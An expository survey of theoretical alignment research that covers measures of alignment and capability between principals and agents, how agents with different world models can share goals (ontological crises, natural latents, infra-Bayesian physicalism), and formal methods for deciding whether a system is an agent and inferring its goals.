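Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get an average payoff of 3, although they would average 4 if they took different routes. A car that chooses the autobahn also fails a passenger who would rather see the sea, whether or not there is a traffic jam.

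Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each with a maximum of 1. Individual alignment compares a principal's utility function with her agent's. In their experiments, they subtract from each function its average over all outcomes and divide by its length, which gives $\bar u$ for the principal and $\bar v$ for the agent. Then

$$IA=1-\tfrac12\lVert\bar u-\bar v\rVert$$

The measure of agreement is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Individual capability is how far an agent gets from the worst toward the best result it could achieve for itself, given what the others do. It has the same form as Kosoy's ratio but uses the agent's own utility instead of the other player's.

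Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the agents' total welfare, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. Collective capability measures how far the agents overcome their conflicting incentives. For perfectly rational agents, it is the share they close of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome. The two cars score 0 if both take the autobahn and 1 if they split up.

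None of the four measures determines another, so an agent can be well aligned but incompetent, and a group of agents can cooperate skillfully without serving its principals. Even perfect individual agents can produce a bad outcome together. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game with two players and two moves in which every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly rational, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the welfare at stake.

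Their main theorem limits the principals' loss. Let $W$ be the principals' average utility and $W^*$ the highest they could have. Then

$$W^*-W\le\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i M_i(1-IA_i)+r\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-CC)(w^*-w_0)\big]+R$$

The first term is the loss from misalignment between principals and agents, where $n$ is the number of principals, $M_i$ is the size of principal $i$'s utilities before rescaling, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how length is defined. The terms in square brackets measure the loss from the agents' own failures. $w^*$ is the agents' best average utility, $w_0$ is the value of their worst equilibrium if they are perfectly rational, $w_\epsilon$ is the corresponding value given their actual mistakes, and $CC$ is collective capability. The factor $r$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. A second bound implies that when collective alignment is high, the best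 achievable average is close to the ideal in which everyone gets a favourite outcome at once.

The remainder $R$ covers a problem that Sourbut and colleagues call calibration. An agent can have exactly the same preferences as its principal but assign utilities ten times as large. If the agents maximise the sum of their own utilities, they will favour that principal. With perfect alignment and capability, the principals reach an outcome where none of them can be made better off without making another worse off, but it maximises their total welfare only if all the agents scale their principals' utilities by the same factor.

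In the example of the hundred plans, with one principal and one perfectly rational agent, individual alignment is 0.83. The theorem allows a loss of up to 199, but the principal can lose at most 99, and does, so the bound is correct but useless in this case. Near-perfect rationality also guarantees little in groups. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any rate of error, however small, there is a game in which errors of that size can reduce the agents' welfare from its ideal level almost to its worst.

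Principals may do better in typical games than in these extreme ones. To test this, Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games for each setting, each with about ten outcomes. They varied one of the four measures and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents coordinate easily in such small games. The relationship held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the bounds became looser. Because the payoffs were random, these results do not show that an agent trained on a proxy and then set to optimise it will do as well.

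In a second experiment, they estimated the four measures from limited samples of play in random games with between ten and ten thousand outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, partly because each sample included both the principal's and the agent's utilities for the outcome. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to work out the agent's utilities. Judging capability requires comparing what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and agents of fixed ability may never produce the better or worse results needed for that comparison.

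## How agents with different models of the world can value the same things

To compare two utility functions, we have to compare the numbers they assign to the same outcomes. This was easy with the hundred plans, because the person and the agent had the same list. But an agent like AIXI assigns value to its own observations, and two agents rarely have the same observations. Suppose a robot receives satellite images and a doctor reads clinic reports, and both want fewer people to have malaria. If the robot's utility is a function of images and the doctor's is a function of reports, no outcome has a number under both functions.

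### Why averaging over a prior is not enough

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) calls this the problem of value ontology. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties its model uses to describe the world. AIXI's ontology contains only its actions and observations, and standard reinforcement learning theory assumes the same of its agents. But people care about many things they never observe, such as how many people in another country have malaria.

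There is an obvious workaround. Let the agent have a utility function $u$ over states of the world $w$, along with a prior that connects those states to what it sees. Each sequence of observations $o$ then gets the average utility of the worlds that might lie behind it:

$$\tilde u(o)=\mathbb{E}[\,u(w)\mid o\,]$$

This is enough for a single agent that only has to choose a policy, since the policy with the highest expected $\tilde u$ also has the highest expected $u$. Kosoy gives three reasons why it is not enough for a theory of agents.

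Suppose a clinic reports no cases. The doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody in the village is ill and a 50% chance that the clinic has closed and 100 people are ill. The report then counts as an average of 50 people ill, which is wrong in both worlds. Learning theorists want to prove that an agent will learn to do well in whichever world is real, and a proof about the average doesn't show that. Such proofs also need assumptions about the utility function. An assumption that is natural for numbers of patients may make little sense for reports, and to check whether it carries over, theorists would have to include the patients in the theory anyway.

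The third reason matters most for alignment. A second doctor with exactly the same goal, who puts the chance of closure at one in ten, will count the same report as 10 people ill, so the two doctors' functions differ even though their goals are the same. Comparing the robot's images with the reports is harder still, because it requires a joint prior over images, reports and patients. Kosoy points out that no natural prior covers every agent's observations at once, so in a theory of this kind we cannot even state that two agents have aligned preferences.

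### Goals that refer to an agent's own model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that people value hidden variables in their own models of the world. A hidden variable, or latent, is something an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, a mother whose daughter lives abroad wants her daughter to be happy. She sees only messages and photographs, which she explains by her daughter's happiness. If the cheerful messages were forged, she would see the same things even if her daughter were unhappy.

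A machine that works for a person must aim at a variable in that person's model of the world. That variable may have no counterpart in the machine's model, or in the world itself. If someone leaves out milk because he wants the household spirit to be content, it is hard to say what would count as helping him, since there is no spirit. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations, lists among the open problems how to assess the actual state of the world by an agent's values when the agent's model is wrong.

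The same problem can arise within one agent as it learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better model but cannot evaluate the states in it, a situation de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

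He proposes mapping each state of the new model back to a state of the old one. If $U$ gives the utilities of old states and $\phi$ maps new states to old ones, the utility of a new state $x$ is $U(\phi(x))$. If the map is uncertain, it gives each old state a probability, and the agent averages the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searches for $\phi$ together with a second map, from old states to new ones, and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other. The program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of a step there, translates the result back,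 and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and it also checks that matched squares look alike to the agent. The table below shows the best result of ten runs, and its last row applies the same map to a different goal.

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
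| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The new middle square is ambiguous because no old square behaves like it. Each of the old inner squares was one step from an end, while the new middle square is two steps from both ends. This is harmless if the agent wants to reach the right end, but an agent that wanted to reach old square 3 now assigns half the value to a square that its old model did not contain.

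De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, which tie the two models together, whereas a person and a machine have different ones. Kosoy has a more general version, in which a goal refers to the states of a deliberately incomplete model and every fuller model must come with a translation back into it. But if two worlds look the same forever and differ in value, the agent can never learn from experience which one it is in. An arbitrary ontology also restricts what the agent can expect to see, and the world may not fit those restrictions.

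### Natural latents

De Blanc looks for the best available translation, while Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation exists. They start from a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures. Yet in practice people understand each other. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it.

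They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and who assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there. Alice explains what she sees with a hidden variable $\Lambda_A$, and Bob uses his own, $\Lambda_B$. Each variable has to satisfy a condition called mediation. Once you know its value, seeing one part of the world tells you nothing more about the other:

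$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The second condition is redundancy, which holds if either part alone is enough to work out the variable:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in a distant one.

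Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know $\Lambda_B$. Then $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent by mediation, and both equal $\Lambda_A$ by redundancy. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so $\Lambda_B$ determines $\Lambda_A$. The converse holds because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his variable, which trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee then requires $X_1$ alone to determine $\Lambda_A$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine $\Lambda_A$ too.

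This gives a way to translate goals from one agent's model to another's. If Alice's utility is $u(\Lambda_A)$ and $\Lambda_A=f(\Lambda_B)$, then $u(f(\Lambda_B))$ expresses the same utility in terms of Bob's variable. If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, only her variable has to be natural, and she doesn't need to know in advance how his model works. This also helps in de Blanc's example of the physicist. If temperature is a natural latent over readings from two parts of a gas, any later theory that predicts the same readings and fully explains the connection between them still determines the temperature, whether or not the theory includes atoms.

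Hardly anything in practice meets the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for error. They measure error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose one variable mediates except for $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits of remaining dependence between the parts, and each part determines another variable except for at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits. The first variable then determines the second to within

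$$\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, except when the bias is close to a half. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines that median to within about 0.12 bits. This means someone who thinks in exact biases can almost always understand someone who thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails".

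The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. The two batches carry roughly 3.9 bits of information about each other, and the median accounts for only about 0.94, so it is a poor mediator. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, using the example of a die, that the bias itself is an approximate natural latent, but no finite batch reveals the exact bias. Suppose Carol instead records which of ten equal bands contains the share of heads. A rough calculation gives an error of 0.4 bits for redundancy and 1 bit for mediation. Narrower bands reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off, because they make the band easier to identify but also reveal more about where in the band the coin's bias lies. The guarantee is therefore much looser for a continuous quantity than the example of the median suggests.

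The main objection is that a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts of the world obey some strict constraint and are otherwise independent, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many distributions lack even an approximate one. They reply that agents who want to communicate can look for the parts of the world where natural latents do exist and use words for those latents. This is reasonable for language and science, where we can choose our concepts, but weaker for values, because people do not choose what they care about for ease of translation. The mother's idea of her daughter's happiness may not be something that any two samples of the daughter's life would each reveal. The theorem also covers only agents who make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world, and these agents must still work out which of their words refer to natural latents.

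Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation" is a rival account of shared concepts. It starts from the problem of storing information efficiently so that one can look up the relevant part later, and examines when two efficient ways of organising the same data must contain roughly the same parts.

### Valuing computations

Natural latents let two agents compare goals if they share some observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to give all agents a common ontology, so that they don't need to translate between their models. In this framework, which Kosoy has since renamed formal computational realism, agents value the computations that the universe runs. For example, an agent that wants diamonds cares about computations that simulate the physics by which it defines diamonds, and an agent that wants Alice to be happy cares about the computations that make up Alice's mind. The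 list of possible computations stays the same even if physicists replace atoms with fields.

The utility functions of all such agents therefore have the same domain. This makes it trivial to define what it means for two agents to have the same goal, as Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Kosoy also hopes to use the framework to detect agents among the computations and to have a machine pursue the goals of one of them, a proposal called computational superimitation.

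The framework must define what it means for the universe to run a computation. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of "computational universes", each of which lists an output for every program. Most of them get some outputs wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the subset of $\Gamma$ that is consistent with everything that physically happens. If every member of $\alpha$ gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, the universe runs that computation, perhaps because someone has used a calculator or laid out 63 tiles in a grid. If $\alpha$ also contains members that give 16 or 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, and the universe does not run the computation. An agent's loss function, the negative of its utility function, takes two inputs: the actual outputs of the programs, and $\alpha$.

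Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform to turn beliefs about physics into beliefs about $\alpha$. Suppose there is just one program, with output 0 or 1, and a screen. If the agent believes that the screen shows the program's output, then a different output would require a different physical world, so the transform produces the belief that the program is running. If the agent believes that the screen is blank whatever the output, then the output could differ without any physical difference, so under the resulting beliefs the program may not be running.

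An infra-Bayesian agent represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, with no weights on them, and plans for the worst one. Kosoy explains that a single distribution would not work here, because the transform would then imply that nearly every program is always running.

### The monotonicity restriction

The original transform never rules out that the universe runs more computations than the evidence requires. With the blank screen, for example, it allows both that the program is running and that it isn't. Now suppose the agent thinks a certain computation is terrible, such as one that amounts to a person in agony. Because the agent plans for the worst, it will always assume that this computation is running and will see no benefit in trying to prevent it. The framework therefore only makes sense for loss functions that never rise when the universe runs more computations. Kosoy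 and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red}),\,L(\text{green})\ge L(\text{both})$$

so the agent must consider it worst to have no experiences and best to have both. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome. For any agent that obeys the principle, the destruction of the universe is the worst outcome, and adding another world can never make things worse, however much suffering that world contains.

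A reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she did not know how the framework could accommodate such outcomes, though she listed some possibilities. She later called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

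Ogren presents a repair, for which Kosoy worked out the mathematics. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities that the old one allows and keeps those in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible, so that no computation runs unless the physical evidence requires it. It then adds back only what consistency requires. In the blank-screen example, it implies that the program is not running. An agent can now have a loss function that rises when the universe runs a mind in agony, and it can act to prevent that. Ogren also shows that a selfish agent with several copies can now weigh the copies' outcomes in many ways, whereas in the old framework it cared only about the copy that was best off.

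The repair introduces a defect that the old transform did not have, which Ogren demonstrates with a case like the blank screen. Suppose the agent starts with no idea what the program outputs, and the conservative transform classifies the program as not running. The agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, although the screen is still blank. The transform now classifies the program as running, because in this framework an agent can be certain of a program's exact output only if something runs it. More precise beliefs should only eliminate possibilities, but here they have added one.

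The framework defines what it means for two agents to share a goal, but nobody has yet proved that an agent of this kind can learn from experience to do well on its own loss function. Ogren considers this lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap.

Some people will also reject the premise that only computations matter. The mother would probably not accept a perfect simulation of a happy daughter in place of her daughter. An agent that values computations has no preference between the two unless the choice affects which other computations run. Ogren considers this an advantage if a machine simulated a person in enough detail for that person to suffer, because such an agent would mind the suffering as much as if it happened in a human brain.

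## Deciding whether a system is an agent and what it wants

Applying a definition of shared goals requires knowing what the goals are. The programmer of a chess engine can read its goal in the source code. With a person, an animal or a trained neural network, an observer must first decide whether the system has goals at all, then infer them from its behaviour or internal structure. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names two uses for a theory that could identify agents and their goals. A machine could treat people as agents and learn their values, and researchers could recognise agents that nobody set out to build, such as those that evolution produced or that might form inside an AI system during training.

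### Every behaviour maximises something

For any policy $\pi$, we can define a utility function $U_\pi$ that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Then $\pi$ achieves the highest possible utility in any world and under any prior. If maximizing some utility function were enough to make a system an agent, a stone would be a perfect agent that wants to lie still, and a person who accidentally fell down the stairs would have wanted to hit each step on the way down.

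The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't exclude such cases, because it puts no limit on what an agent may want. *Ideal agent*, a reference page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, objects that the theorem describes only behaviour, and only over a set of independent choices. Dovetail reserves the term "utility maximizer" for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. This excludes the stone, but applying it to a brain or a neural network would require recognising the algorithm inside. Most work on the problem therefore still starts from behaviour and adds a condition that contrived goals fail.

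### Simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

The natural condition to add is simplicity. "She wants to win at chess" is a much shorter explanation of a player's moves than a list of the moves. But people make mistakes, so an explanation of their behaviour has to include both their goals and how they go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that simplicity is then not enough to identify the goals.

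Suppose a woman buys a cake every morning on her way to work. Here are four explanations for why she does this, and what a helpful machine would do if it believed each one.

| Her goal | How she acts on it | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Sensibly | Bring her cake |
| Good health | Sensibly, except that she gives in near bakeries | Suggest another route |
| None | From fixed habit | Nothing in particular |
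| Avoiding cake | By always doing the opposite of what would serve her | Keep cake away from her |

All four predict that she will buy a cake tomorrow. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each consists of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with her behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Whatever $\pi$ is, every reward function forms a compatible pair with the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. We therefore can't infer anything about her goals from her behaviour alone.

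Watching a person for longer doesn't help an observer work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, and so can predict everything she will do. Two familiar problems with inferring a reward function are less serious. An observer can't learn the function's unit and zero point from behaviour, but they don't affect what she prefers. And if she always acted optimally, an observer who saw her in enough different environments could work out the rest of the function.

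A machine that doesn't know a person's reward function also can't protect her by being cautious. Everitt and colleagues proved that for any policy the machine follows, some possible reward function makes her loss, compared with the best policy, at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could cause. Suppose the machine must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 to her and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. If it presses the wrong one, she loses 2 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, and no policy has a better worst case.

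To test whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But turning the policy $\pi$ into a compatible pair takes only a few extra lines of code. One such pair combines a planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever $\pi$ does. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. A reasonable explanation of the woman's behaviour must also contain her policy and record which parts of it are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it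 to be longer.

They also show that simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward function as if it had the reverse sign. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so for every reasonable explanation there is one of nearly the same length in which she wants the reverse of everything and always fails to get it. It costs two minus signs.

These results depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation of human behaviour has the shortest code. However, to choose such a language, the designer would already have to know which explanation was right. Armstrong and Mindermann call their claims semi-formal and limit them to "reasonable" languages,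 a term nobody has managed to define.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method of inferring goals needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. Engineers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose better actions and make only random errors. Under this assumption, the woman who eats cake every morning very likely wants cake, since random errors would not repeat daily. If she is giving in to temptation each time, the method treats a systematic mistake as a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often call one another irrational and often agree about it, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Theorists then need to find good assumptions and state them.

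### Kosoy's measure of agency

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a measure of intelligence that avoids asking what a system wants. It sets every system the same task, which is to earn reward across all computable environments $\mu$, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. AIXI has the highest score by definition. A brilliant agent that cares about paperclips and not about the reward signal may score badly, so we can't use the measure to find out what an unfamiliar system wants.

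The score also depends heavily on which universal computer is used to measure the lengths of the programs. If the shortest programs on that computer describe worlds that reward lying still, the stone does well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes choices of computer that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The paper also proves that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore can't single out intelligent agents either.

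Kosoy's answer, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is to let the goal and the computer vary and to charge for describing them. She calls the result the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi':\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\right)$$

The formula covers every computable utility function $U$ with values between 0 and 1, and every universal computer $M$, which determines a prior $\zeta_M$ of the kind AIXI has. For each such interpretation of the system, the first term is the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the system's policy $\pi$ at maximising $U$ under that prior. The second term subtracts the length of the shortest description of $U$ and $M$ together. The system's score is the largest difference that any interpretation gives.

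Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aim of winning at chess and a suitable prior together take 1,000 bits to describe, and that the shortest program that plays as well as a certain machine is 50,000 bits long. The interpretation "it wants to win at chess" then gives the machine a score of 49,000 bits. The contrived utility function $U_\pi$, which rewards the machine for doing exactly what it does, gives a score of about zero or less. Describing $U_\pi$ includes describing the machine's behaviour, which takes about $K(\pi)$ bits. The shortest program that does at least as well by $U_\pi$ can't be longer than $K(\pi)$, because the machine's own policy does that well. The stone scores low on any interpretation, because a very short program does everything it does.

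The same reasoning shows that no computable policy can score much more than $K(\pi)$, and Kosoy suggests interpreting $g$ as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. She also notes that AIXI's score is infinite, because no program of finite length does as well, and that there are computable policies of arbitrarily high complexity nearly all of whose bits contribute to their agency. Changing the universal computer used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant, which is not guaranteed for Legg–Hutter intelligence.

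Kosoy presents ADAM as evidence against Armstrong and Mindermann's view that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. I think the two are compatible, because ADAM makes the kind of assumption they call for.

The formula assumes that a system is good at getting what it wants, which rules out cases like a woman who wants to avoid cake but always fails. The formula does not justify this assumption.

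A commenter on the agenda pointed out that a powerful agent can have a low score if it is simple. A program that searches through all possible plans by brute force is short, and a few more symbols can make it search for an astronomically long time. Such a program could pursue its goal extremely well, but its score must be low because its policy has a short description. Kosoy agreed and said she expects this version of ADAM to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure of complexity that also counts computing time. Nobody can calculate the current score for an actual system, because neither Kolmogorov complexity nor AIXI's prior is computable.

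### Whether the inferred goal is unique

A high score shows that some goal explains a system's behaviour well, but quite different goals might explain it equally well. Kosoy studies the simplest case, in which the prior is known and the system's score is infinite. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$, the two must be locally equivalent. This means that around every possible history $x$ there is a neighbourhood of similar histories $y$ on which

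$$U_1(y)=\alpha\,U_2(y)+\beta$$

for some $\alpha>0$ and $\beta$. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may differ from one neighbourhood to the next.

The conjecture is false. Kosoy gave a counterexample after a reader asked whether one could change the utility function far away from anything the policy does. Let $U_2$ be zero after some action that the policy never takes, and equal to $U_1$ everywhere else. Since zero is the lowest possible utility, taking that action is no better than before, and the policy is still optimal. But $U_1$ may assign different utilities to histories that follow the action, while $U_2$ assigns them all zero, so no positive $\alpha$ can make the two functions match there. Another reader found a policy that always takes the same action and is optimal for two utility functions that are not locally equivalent. Kosoy has suggested ways to repair the conjecture, and some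 weaker version may be true.

In an everyday version of the counterexample, someone who would never take up smuggling gives no sign of whether she would rather smuggle gold or diamonds. This hardly matters for predicting her, but it could matter to a machine that acts for her, since a more capable agent may well reach situations she has always avoided, and her behaviour gives no evidence of what she would want there. Kosoy nonetheless hopes to use ADAM in her proposal for computational superimitation.

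### A causal test

ADAM measures a policy by how hard it is to match. Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents*, instead start from the idea that an agent acts as it does because of what its actions bring about. They test whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A stone thrown at a window would follow the same path if glass were soft, but a boy who threw it to hear the crash probably wouldn't have thrown it.

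"Discovering Agents" tests whether a system is an agent by using a causal graph with two kinds of variable. The object-level variables are facts such as where the cheese is, which way a mouse runs and whether it eats. Each has a mechanism variable, which describes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's movement is its policy, and the mechanism for eating is the rule by which its movements lead to cheese. An experimenter can change that rule, for instance by moving the cheese to wherever the mouse doesn't run, and see whether the policy changes. If it does, the movement is a decision. If the policy changes only when the rule for cheese changes, and not when the experimenter repaints the walls, that is evidence that the mouse wants cheese.

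Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating when the room is below 20 degrees, and an electrician rewires it to turn on an air conditioner instead. On a cold morning, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat's rule didn't respond to the change in its effects, so the device on the wall fails the test.

But if the electrician had told the manufacturer in advance, an engineer would have designed a thermostat that switches on above 20 degrees. If the design process counts as part of the mechanism behind the thermostat's behaviour, that behaviour does depend on its effects, and the thermostat passes the test. The same is true of a trained neural network. With its weights fixed, it may behave as before when its actions stop working, but training would have given it a different policy if those actions had had different effects from the start.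 The result of the test therefore depends on how far back the person applying it chooses to go. One might say that the real agent is the engineer who designed the thermostat, but it is harder to give a similar answer for an insect, whose habits come from evolution.

The boundary of the system raises a similar problem. An observer could draw it around the sensor, the sensor and the switch, or the whole heating system, and describe the goal as a warm room or as a particular reading on the sensor. The test doesn't determine which of these descriptions to use. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the test also requires someone to label the variables as object-level or mechanism by hand, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

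### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues instead propose a numerical measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility function $U$.

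A goal doesn't imply any particular behaviour until we say how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. At each level they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its degree of success. These policies form the set $\Pi_U$. The measure compares the best predictor in this set with a random guess:

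$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, where $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes the decision and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The mouse sees the cheese and runs towards it with probability 0.8. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. In this case $\Pi_U$ consists of policies that run towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the best predictor is the one with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, its average score is

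$$0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx-0.50$$

A random guess scores $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

These numbers measure the evidence that a mouse is seeking cheese rather than moving at random. Each run of the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favour of cheese-seeking, so after ten runs the odds are about a thousand to one. For the mouse that succeeds four times in five, ten typical runs give odds of only about seven to one. An observer who doesn't know the policy can estimate the measure by averaging over records of the mouse's behaviour.

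MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the utility function. An older method, which puts the utility function directly into a formula for noisy choice, does depend on the unit. It predicts the perfect mouse better if the cheese is worth 2 than if it is worth 1, although the mouse's preferences are the same. They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect, so the stone scores zero for the goal of making the sun rise. A completely random policy scores zero for every goal.

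The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a clumsy player in a long game may score higher than the perfect mouse. We can compare one system's scores for different goals in the same setting, but comparisons between settings mean little. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance, but leave this out for simplicity.

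When the goal is unknown, the measure takes the best score over a class of utility functions. For example, an investigator might suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The score then depends heavily on which class is chosen. A mouse that always runs left finds the cheese half the time, and it scores zero for the goal of getting cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being at the left end. If the class contains every utility function, it includes $U_\pi$, and every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. ADAM deals with contrived goals by penalizing their length, while MEG relies on the investigator to leave them out.

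MEG and ADAM score a thermostat very differently. If the room is cold half the time and the thermostat always switches correctly, MEG gives it a goal-directedness of 0.69 towards a comfortable room, the same as the perfect mouse. ADAM gives it a very low score, because a device with $n$ internal states can score at most roughly $n\log n$ and a thermostat has only a couple of states. MEG is therefore suited to checking whether a system's success at a particular goal is an accident. Finding sophisticated agents among unfamiliar systems would need something closer to ADAM, though no one can compute ADAM itself.

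### Whether people have a utility function

All of these methods involve finding a utility function, which people may not have. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be placed on the common scale a utility function requires. They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They propose that AI systems meet standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, instead of matching anyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards.

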